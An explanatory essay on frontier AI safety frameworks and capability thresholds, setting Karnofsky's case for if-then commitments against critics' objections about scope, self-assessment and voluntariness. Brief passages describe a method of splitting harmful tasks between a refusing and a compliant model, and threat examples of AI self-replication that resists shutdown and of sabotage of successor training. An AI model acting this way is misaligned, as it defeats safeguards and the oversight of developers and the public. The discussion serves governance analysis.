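# Objections from AI ethics researchers to if-then safety commitments based on capability thresholds

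## What if-then safety commitments are and who objects to them

An if-then safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer about what it will do if one of its models becomes able to do something dangerous. It usually says that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay if they are not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a document based on such promises, as do at least nine other companies. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Most of the promises concern catastrophes that have not happened, such as a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a chatbot's advice. Researchers who study the harm that AI systems already do, along with some safety engineers, object that the promises leave out that harm, that developers assess their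 own work, and that nobody can enforce the promises.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international-affairs think tank. His worked example begins with a "tripwire" capability. Suppose a model's advice could give a malicious user a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to undo the model's training to refuse. Until the developer can meet both conditions, it should neither deploy nor keep the model.

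Nobody can directly test whether a model has reached this tripwire, because that would mean asking amateurs to build the weapon and release it. Developers mostly use tests that are easier than the real task, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these tests will probably fail at the real task, provided the testers prompted and equipped it well, but a good score is much weaker evidence that it would succeed. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer that requires the safeguards when tests suggest the model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it is past it.

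### Capability as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, counting both likelihood and severity, above which someone must act. In an example from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Older industries use specific numbers. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such figures reflect a risk tolerance,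 the amount of risk that a society or a person is willing to bear.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the more principled of the two, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to carry decisions. They recommend working backwards. A company first decides how much risk is too much, then maps the paths from a model to the harm, and then works out at which capability the risk would pass the limit. That capability becomes the threshold, and the company relies mainly on it from then on, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what will happen. (Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easier still to measure. The EU's AI Act uses it, with a line at 10^25 operations, but Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.)

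A capability can serve as the trigger for an if-then commitment because it is often necessary for a harm to occur. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have for a given path to severe harm. If a model lacks them, it cannot cause harm by that path, and nobody has to estimate a probability. A model that has them will not necessarily cause harm, since the damage depends on who uses it, for what, and behind which safeguards. Capability thresholds also do not help with harms that require no unusual capability, such as a hiring tool ranking women below equally qualified men.

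In practice, companies used capability thresholds as a proxy for a risk tolerance that none of them had stated. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers had set these thresholds without first setting a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept, which left it uncertain whether the thresholds kept risk to an acceptable level.

### From the first policies to the Seoul commitments

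Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter security and deployment rules at each level. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its grade after mitigation was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that grade was high or below. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It set thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, but did not specify which safeguards went with each level.

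The same month, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable", and to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments are worded more loosely than the resulting frameworks. A signatory could define its thresholds by model capabilities, but could instead use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment.

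Most of the companies that have published a framework use capability thresholds. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025, so eight signatories had none. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it introduced the concept behind the frameworks in 2023. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The three companies without capability thresholds were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Cohere and NVIDIA were also the only two of the twelve to list unlawful discrimination among the risks they covered. Two companies are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is what one would expect if using capability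 as the measure also narrows the range of harms a framework covers.

Lawmakers and regulators have since adopted the if-then format. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add other measures. Under both, the developer still sets the thresholds.

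### How the frameworks work

The table compares the three best-known frameworks. Anthropic's column describes version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July 2026. The other two columns describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 |
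| Risk areas | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Levels | Four thresholds, two of them for weapons | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels |
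| Safeguards | A company plan for each threshold, beside a stricter recommendation for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before deployment and security during development; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Security for model weights; limits on deployment |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

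"Misaligned" here means pursuing goals the system's developers did not intend. The three companies' lists share a form but only partly overlap. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and only Google DeepMind has one for manipulation. OpenAI had a category for persuasion in 2023 but dropped it in version 2.

The companies' thresholds are most comparable for biological weapons, but even there they differ in kind. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training in creating a known threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. If that baseline moved with the market instead of staying fixed, each new model would add only a little to the last one and might never cross the threshold. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is significant help to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind asks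 whether the help would result in additional expected harm "at severe scale", which makes its threshold partly a risk threshold.

Anthropic's document has changed the most. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic could deploy or store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were past one and the required safeguards were in place. This closely follows the if-then form, though it allowed interim measures when Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ninth version in under three years. For future capability levels, Anthropic has dropped fixed lists of controls, which it found too rigid. It now recommends that any developer in the industry past a threshold make "a strong argument" that catastrophe will not follow. This is similar to what safety engineers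 already called a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting.

The "if" is also no longer limited to capabilities. Anthropic titles the column "Capability or usage threshold", and the entry on misaligned systems applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. Testing the model alone could not establish either condition, because both depend on how an organisation uses it.

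Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had met an earlier version required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it reworded the definition in April and again in July. The current version is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale, a doubled year brings roughly an 81-fold gain.

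On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with a document from the day before, in which Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the filing concerns the pace of research across models. But this is an odd capability threshold, because a company can cross it before any existing model has. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the models of mid-July were past the threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

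Crossing the threshold requires Anthropic to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development inside the company, test the model's behaviour systematically, and write risk reports that are open to outside review. It does not by itself require Anthropic to stop, because a rewrite in February 2026 made the promise to delay depend on what competitors are doing.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on what to deploy or develop next. They report the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it. The board and the trust must approve the report only where Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other developers already impose. The trust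 can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. This is more outside scrutiny than the 2023 policy provided for, but the company still makes the decision.

### The critics

"AI ethics researcher" is a loose label for the people who object to if-then safety commitments. They come from several disciplines, and some work on safety by any definition.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York that studies the power of the technology industry. She trained as a safety engineer, has worked on nuclear plants and other systems whose failure can kill people, and worked with OpenAI on a hazard analysis of its early code-writing model. Sarah Myers West, a social scientist and former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, is the institute's co-executive director. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of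 California, Berkeley, became known for audits of commercial facial-analysis software, which found that it erred most often on darker-skinned women. Much of her later work is about who should audit AI systems and what powers they should have.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is the hardest of these critics to classify as an ethics researcher rather than a safety researcher, because she writes about existential risk. She is concerned about accumulative harm, which is serious damage built up from many smaller harms that would not cross a threshold individually. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil* together at Princeton, are sceptical of forecasts of sudden catastrophe and doubt that anyone can judge how safe a model is without looking at where and how people use it.

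These critics do not form a school, and they do not all press the same points. Their objections come down to three.

- **Scope:** thresholds for catastrophic capabilities pass over present-day harm, meaning harm from AI systems already deployed, such as discrimination, dangerous advice to users or mistaken targeting in war.
- **Self-assessment:** the developer sets its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests and decides whether it has passed.
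- **Voluntariness:** a company that makes the promise can also rewrite it, and those whom the promise is supposed to protect cannot enforce it.

Many people whose main worry is catastrophe share the critics' concerns about companies assessing themselves and making only voluntary commitments. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would cover risk assessment, auditing and "embedded evaluators", outside examiners with access like that of employees. By calling for a law, Amodei concedes that voluntary promises are not enough, though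 his proposal is poor evidence of how Anthropic behaves without one.

There is much less agreement on scope. Anthropic confines its policy to catastrophic risks, meaning harms on the order of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It says it considers other risks important too, but leaves them to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy, though, mainly sets rules for customers and does not commit the developer to hold back a model because an earlier one caused harm.

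## Why their authors tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities

The people who designed if-then commitments wanted developers to prepare for dangers that no model yet posed, without slowing work on models that would never pose them. Karnofsky has made their case at greatest length, first in his Carnegie Endowment primer and then in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024). He disclosed in the second paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial stake, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He has since joined Anthropic, where he led the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre that studies how to govern AI. These ties are a reason to discount his judgement of how far to trust the companies, though they don't make his arguments wrong.

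### The weapons example in detail

Karnofsky is concerned about a model that could give someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a substantial chance (for instance, more than 10 per cent) of building a chemical or biological weapon. At present only a small percentage of people have the expertise to do this, and far fewer also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the need for that expertise. Karnofsky acknowledges that the danger also depends on the rest of society, since strict enough controls on materials or DNA synthesis might stop even an attacker with expert advice. He would prepare anyway, in case models gain the capability before those controls are in place.

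Nobody can run the direct test with a real weapon, but other tests can come closer to it than quiz questions do. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless substitute, and testers could compare those who had the model with a control group who had only textbooks and a search engine. A human expert could also stand in for a future model by answering volunteers' questions over chat. The transcripts would show where amateurs get stuck, and testers could turn those points into quick questions for real models. If amateurs fail even with an expert's help, a model with an expert's knowledge is less of a worry.

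The safeguards are difficult to build. To keep users from getting the advice, a developer can train the model to refuse, have another AI system monitor requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Karnofsky suggests that a "red team" try to break these protections and approve them only if it fails. When he wrote, users could talk models out of almost any refusal, and he saw no guarantee that anyone would solve this by a particular date. Protecting the weights takes many measures at once, since one weak point can make the others useless.

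Karnofsky expects that the duty to wait for these safeguards would usually mean pausing development when the first warning signs appear. But from the beginning, the duty had an exception for competitors' progress. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which set out the original idea, let a developer continue if it believed that other developers' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky's version is looser, and would release a developer once someone not bound by the commitments was close to building a more capable model.

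### Agreeing on conditions instead of dates

People disagree sharply about whether AI will soon have capabilities like these, but they can support the same if-then commitment without settling that question. Someone who expects the capability next year expects strict safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the developer to run some tests and carry on. METR hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium on AI development as well as people who thought it was too early to worry.

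METR added the proviso that the tests must be accurate enough, which has proved hard to satisfy. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company put the safeguards in place as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Evidently, people can agree on a condition and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

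Karnofsky had proposed a partial answer in December 2024, which was to pair each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. A model that passed might still be unable to do real damage, but no practical test would be left to show this. The developer should then arguably assume that the model may well have the capability, and act accordingly. This rule resolves doubt in favour of safeguards, which is a sensible default for weapons of mass destruction, but it also means that a high score places a burden on the company running the test.

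### Safeguards that need a head start

Security against determined thieves and refusals that hold up under attack can take a long time to develop. A company that has named a dangerous capability can forecast when its models will reach it and hire accordingly. Anthropic has said that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence of these policies, argues that even preliminary ones reduce risk by creating urgency and by making a pause more likely if the work falls behind.

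In its 2026 assessment, Anthropic said its policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders cannot tell what the company would have built without the policy, but its account at least illustrates the mechanism Karnofsky had in mind, in which a named threshold gives people inside a company a deadline.

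If-then commitments mostly restrict models that have the dangerous capability. A developer whose model is nowhere near a tripwire has to run the tests and do little else. This matters to Karnofsky because he sees delays to useful products as a real drawback, and METR expected that models able to help with biological weapons would also be very useful for medical research. Open models, whose weights the developer publishes, would be affected most, because the commitment could rule out releasing them at all. Karnofsky left open whether that would be worth it. He thought some risks might justify tighter security at a company that keeps its weights private but not the loss of an open model.

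Karnofsky also saw voluntary commitments as a prototype for law. Companies would try out tests and safeguards and learn which were practical, giving regulators something to copy. In September 2024 he sketched a timeline in which more institutions would publish commitments over the next one to two years, formal standards and outside audits would follow, and regulation might be possible in as little as two years or so. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued that releasing frameworks early and improving them later may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. He saw no reason for companies to wait for careful cost-benefit analysis before committing to safeguards, since they were not waiting for it before building more powerful models.

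Karnofsky still makes this part of the argument after moving to Anthropic. The July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* lists prototyping policies that regulators could mandate as one of the main ways he thinks a frontier company can reduce risk.

### Harms that have to be prevented

Karnofsky designed if-then commitments mainly for cases where prevention is both feasible and important. As a reference point for catastrophic damage, he cites estimates that Covid-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion. Waiting for an engineered pandemic before starting to build safeguards would be unacceptable, even though people deal with the faults of many products by responding after harm occurs. If the dangerous capability arrived quickly, there would also be no time to build safeguards after it appeared.

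Some large harms are also hard to reverse. A company cannot recall model weights that a thief has copied. METR's second example, after weapons, was a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Such a model might be impractical to shut down if even a few people supported it.

For harms like these, a harm trigger (a condition, based on observed harm, that obliges a developer to act) would take effect only after the event it was supposed to prevent. A capability is a more useful signal because testers can look for it before anyone is hurt. This is a strong argument against replacing capability thresholds with harm triggers, but not against using both.

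Karnofsky contrasts these cases with fraud. If a model made large-scale fraud easy, the early incidents might lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and they could contain the problem before the damage became very large. But this works only if the early victims notice their losses and somebody can pay for a defence. Banks usually meet both conditions, but job applicants usually do not know when a hiring tool has ranked them unfairly low, so people may not learn from the early cases.

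### How Karnofsky would choose the tripwires

By late 2024 companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

- A plausible threat connects the capability to harm.
- The safeguards are difficult, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away without any if-then commitment.
- The potential damage is very high, even allowing for the countermeasures society would take.
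- The description is precise enough for someone to design a limit eval around it.
- The capability might emerge relatively soon.

For the third criterion, he looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, a safeguard should prevent more expected damage than it costs, including the cost of delaying useful applications, but he and his collaborators made rough estimates in practice. He wrote that none of the underlying threat analysis had been developed into an in-depth public report, and that judgement calls about likelihood and acceptable risk would always play a large part.

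This produced six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where AI could guide a novice to a basic weapon or help a moderately resourced state develop advanced ones. Two concern cyberattacks, where AI could raise such a state's abilities to the level of the best intelligence services or greatly speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities. The other two are making professional persuasion much cheaper and automating AI research. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others.

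Two of the six involve something other than a single catastrophe. For software vulnerabilities, Karnofsky added up the damage from many attacks over a year, which he thought might reach tens of billions of dollars. For persuasion, the harm is to the legitimacy of elections, and he did not try to estimate it in dollars. So his criteria do not exclude a harm merely because it accumulates or is hard to measure. These two differ from discrimination in hiring mainly in that each depends on a specific new ability that testers could look for in advance.

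### What the defenders concede

Karnofsky's list of his proposal's limitations overlaps a good deal with the critics' objections, and he concedes almost all of their objection to relying on voluntary commitments. He writes that such commitments alone "are unlikely to keep risks low" and should not be expected to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. As a given level of capability gets cheaper, more developers will reach it, and they become less likely to all follow the same practices. He concludes that the framework needs regulation and probably international coordination, and that regulators should be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. METR edited its 2023 post a month after publication because readers worried that it would seem to present the policies as a good substitute for regulation. The remaining disagreement is about the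 period before regulation arrives, and whether voluntary promises bring regulation closer.

He concedes less about self-assessment. He accepts that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, and that the framework's long-run success probably depends on qualified outside auditors. Until those exist, he points to company boards, staff who might notice a breach, and the companies' stated intentions to commission audits. These offer weak protection when test results are as ambiguous as Anthropic's were. GovAI reports that Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic's side gave this as a reason for the 2026 rewrite. Any if-then commitment creates the same incentive when the company that would pay for the safeguards also decides whether they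 are due, and the incentive grows as the safeguards get stricter.

Karnofsky writes that if-then commitments "are not a good fit for all risks from AI". They fit poorly with risks that build up over many relatively small incidents rather than a few discrete catastrophes. He argues that these risks may be too hard to anticipate or prepare for, and that it may be best to handle them by noticing and reacting to dangerous developments. He adds that the most important risks may not be the ones getting attention today.

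Karnofsky directly concedes the point about accumulative harm here. His reason does not extend to much of the present-day harm that the critics have in mind, because discrimination by hiring tools and dangerous advice from chatbots have already happened, so nobody needs foresight to prepare for them. He also does not say who should notice harm, or what would oblige a developer to react once someone had noticed it.

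## The harms that capability thresholds leave out

Critics who object to the scope of capability thresholds claim that the thresholds omit present-day harm, and that the attention the thresholds attract displaces work on it. Critics often make these claims together, but each needs separate evidence, because a company can leave discrimination out of its framework without taking money or time from anyone who works on discrimination. Anyone can check for omissions by reading the frameworks, but displacement is a causal claim and is much harder to establish.

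### What Anthropic's first policy measured

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticized the first version of Anthropic's policy about two weeks before the company replaced it. She treated the policy as a measurement model, which social scientists use to estimate things they cannot observe. For example, a statistician can estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending from criminal history and drug use. Such a model is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results.

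Anthropic's policy infers catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe, from a model's capabilities, its scores on weapons-related tasks, the findings of red teams, and the setting in which the company deploys or stores the model. Anthropic combined this evidence into an AI Safety Level and promised to repeat the tests each time training compute grew fourfold. The levels rank models by risk but don't show how much riskier one level is than the next.

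The validity of the levels depended on how Anthropic defined a catastrophe. It defined one as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". If that definition is too narrow, the company will underestimate the risk even if its tests are flawless.

Kasirzadeh objects to the singular in "an AI model". Developers increasingly connect models to each other and to other software, and several models that are each below a threshold might be above it together. She cites work by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt on how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent steps of a project to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy but harmful steps to a weaker model that doesn't. Testing either model alone would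 not show what the two can do together.

The same thing could happen without an attacker if companies automate work in many areas at once and the combined effect is worse than any single system could produce. Developers can also make a model more capable after testing it, by building software around it or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but she doubts that the results would carry over to the real world well enough to rely on them alone.

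She also objects to "directly caused", because AI could contribute a great deal to a catastrophe without being its immediate cause. For example, competition to build advanced models could turn into an international arms race and make war more likely, or AI-powered misinformation could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions. An analyst could try to map such causal chains in advance, though she concedes that predicting long-term indirect effects is enormously complex.

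That concession matters more than she acknowledges. Almost any widely used technology contributes indirectly to something terrible, so a company could not use a definition that counted every contributing cause to decide which models to hold back.

The words "wouldn't have occurred without it" narrow the definition further. If two rival companies sell models that would have served an attacker equally well, the catastrophe would have occurred without either one, so the definition, read literally, excludes it.

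Anthropic has since dropped this wording. Its current policy defines catastrophic risk by severity alone, without requiring that a model cause the harm directly or giving figures for deaths or damage. Two of its four thresholds now describe indirect routes to catastrophe. The threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, such as a system manipulating how the company trains its successors. The threshold for automated research exists partly because faster research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. Anthropic also now publishes risk reports covering all its deployed models, which partly addresses Kasirzadeh's point about collections of models, although it does not control other companies' models.

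Her objections about causation therefore apply much less to the 2026 policy than to the one she read, but the bar for severity is just as high. A hiring tool that discriminates against a million applicants is far less severe than an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, whether or not it causes the harm directly.

Her other four challenges concern how Anthropic built its scale and who is accountable for the results. The biosafety levels Anthropic copied stop at four, but it left its own highest levels undefined, so the standard could keep moving as models improved. It did not justify its figures for deaths and damage, or explain who has the authority to choose them. Red teams can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. And nothing held a developer responsible for placing a model at too low a level.

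Kasirzadeh nevertheless calls the frameworks a significant step. She wants companies to revise them with a wider range of experts, add further frameworks for the risks they miss, or make them part of regulation.

### Damage that never crosses a threshold

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) connects existential risk to harms that AI ethics researchers already study, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure personal data, job losses and discrimination. Most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources. Kasirzadeh proposes that catastrophe could also come from a series of these smaller disruptions, which gradually weaken society until some trigger, possibly unrelated to AI, causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her complaint about missed routes to catastrophe is different from the complaint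 that discrimination matters in its own right.

She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other. A small disturbance spreads through the connections between economic, political and military systems and may grow along the way, as when one power station's failure overloads the next. Past some critical point, another small disturbance abruptly changes the whole system.

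An invented example shows how such a harm could occur without triggering any capability threshold. A flood threatens a city of two million people, and officials order everyone to leave. In normal times, 90 per cent would obey and 200,000 people would stay. If 1 in 100 of those who stayed died, the flood would kill 2,000 people.

Now suppose that thirty AI products have been in use in the city for some years. One wrongly accused thousands of residents of benefit fraud. Others made it easy to imitate an official's voice, or filled local news sites with made-up stories. Each has made people slightly less likely to believe the authorities and lowered the share who obey by one percentage point. Only 60 per cent now leave. Of the 800,000 who stay, 8,000 die, which is 6,000 more than before.

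Six thousand deaths would have counted as a catastrophe by Anthropic's 2023 figures. But each product accounts for only 200 of them, the immediate cause was the flood, and no product needed an unusual ability. A company that tested its model for every capability in its framework would have found nothing wrong. The example also assumes that the effects only add up. If they made each other worse, as Kasirzadeh expects, the total would be higher and each company's responsibility would be even harder to determine.

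The argument's weakness is that nobody has measured the actual quantities involved. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* compares accumulating AI harm to greenhouse gases, where individually minor emissions add up to a serious problem. But scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and estimate the effect of another tonne, while trust in institutions has no comparable unit. Kasirzadeh does not try to establish in her paper where a critical threshold for social harm would lie. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing systems could make other existential risks worse, and it also left estimates of likelihood to later research.

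Accumulative catastrophe is a plausible mechanism, but little quantitative evidence supports it. Karnofsky, who accepts that if-then commitments fit this kind of risk poorly, admitted a similar lack of published analysis behind his own tripwires. But a company can test a model for a weapons capability, while nobody has yet described a test for when a society can absorb no more disruption.

### Targeting systems, broken software and chatbots

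Much of the harm AI does today is serious even if it never adds up to a catastrophe. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that a fixation on hypothetical chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has hidden the ways armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military used in Gaza. They write that these systems made error-prone predictions from personal data, and that their use facilitated a significant civilian death toll.

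Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that frontier safety frameworks cover, so a broader framework at OpenAI or Anthropic would not have prevented those deaths. Much of their evidence about foundation models in 2024 consisted of sales pitches. Microsoft had proposed using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions, and the defence contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. They also cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often escalated a conflict. This evidence supports a warning about how general-purpose models were likely to be used, but it is weak evidence that the frameworks had already failed to prevent harm.

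Their paper does identify a harm that a capability threshold would be unlikely to detect. A model that summarises intercepted messages for a targeting officer is using skills that its developer advertises. The safeguards in a frontier safety framework are designed to stop terrorists and thieves, not a government customer with a contract. The model may be useful for targeting as much because of the personal information in its training data as because of any special ability. Attackers can extract some of that data by querying the model, so securing the weights does not solve the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues would keep personal data out of training and consider separating military models from commercial ones.

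They aimed most of this criticism at US government policy, especially a 2023 executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their description of the weapons risk as hypothetical is also dated, since by February 2026 Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that its models' biological risk was low, but neither point makes the military uses less real.

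A different kind of harm comes from systems that do not work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) complained that both critics and promoters of AI tend to assume that it does what its sellers claim. They started with a database of more than 800 incidents, collected largely by journalists, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly intelligent system did harm because it failed. Some systems attempted the impossible, such as inferring criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in use, or could never do what their sellers said.

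In Michigan, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition on members of Congress with the default settings, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter setting, but it had used the looser one in its own marketing, and at least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

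These reported failures cannot show how often AI systems fail, but they do show that capability thresholds can miss harms caused by systems that work badly. A threshold takes effect when a model becomes good at something, whereas MIDAS did harm because it was bad at detecting fraud. Raji and colleagues also called fears of losing control of highly intelligent AI extremely premature. That claim is harder to defend now that Anthropic reports meeting its threshold for automated research, but advances in frontier models don't fix badly built systems like MIDAS.

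Recent cases have also involved the frontier companies' own products. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images.

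Neither case depended on an ability anywhere near a catastrophic threshold, since conversation and photo editing are ordinary features. A death like Raine's would not trigger any action under OpenAI's framework, even if a court found the company at fault. The critics are right that the leading frameworks omit such harms, though researchers at Berkeley have since proposed thresholds that would cover discrimination. The frameworks' defenders mostly don't dispute the omission, but they disagree with the critics about whether it matters.

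### The reply that other rules cover these harms

Defenders reply that separate policies can cover separate harms, as Anthropic's safety policy and usage policy do. Anthropic wants its safety policy to stay focused on the central measures against catastrophe, so it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond those measures. This is a reasonable way to run a company, because when the first frameworks appeared, laws against discrimination and unsafe products had existed for decades, but no law dealt specifically with a chatbot that could help to build a biological weapon.

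The critics themselves have set out much of the legal side of this argument. Raji and colleagues wrote that "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". They went through the American law that could apply:

- **Consumer protection:** The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive anyone. It can also act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid.
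- **Product safety:** The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ban or recall products that physically injure people, and other agencies have similar powers over cars and loans.
- **Product liability:** Someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker without having bought or used it.
- **Discrimination:** When a hiring tool screens out a protected group, the tool must at least be good at predicting what it claims to predict, and a broken one fails on that ground alone.

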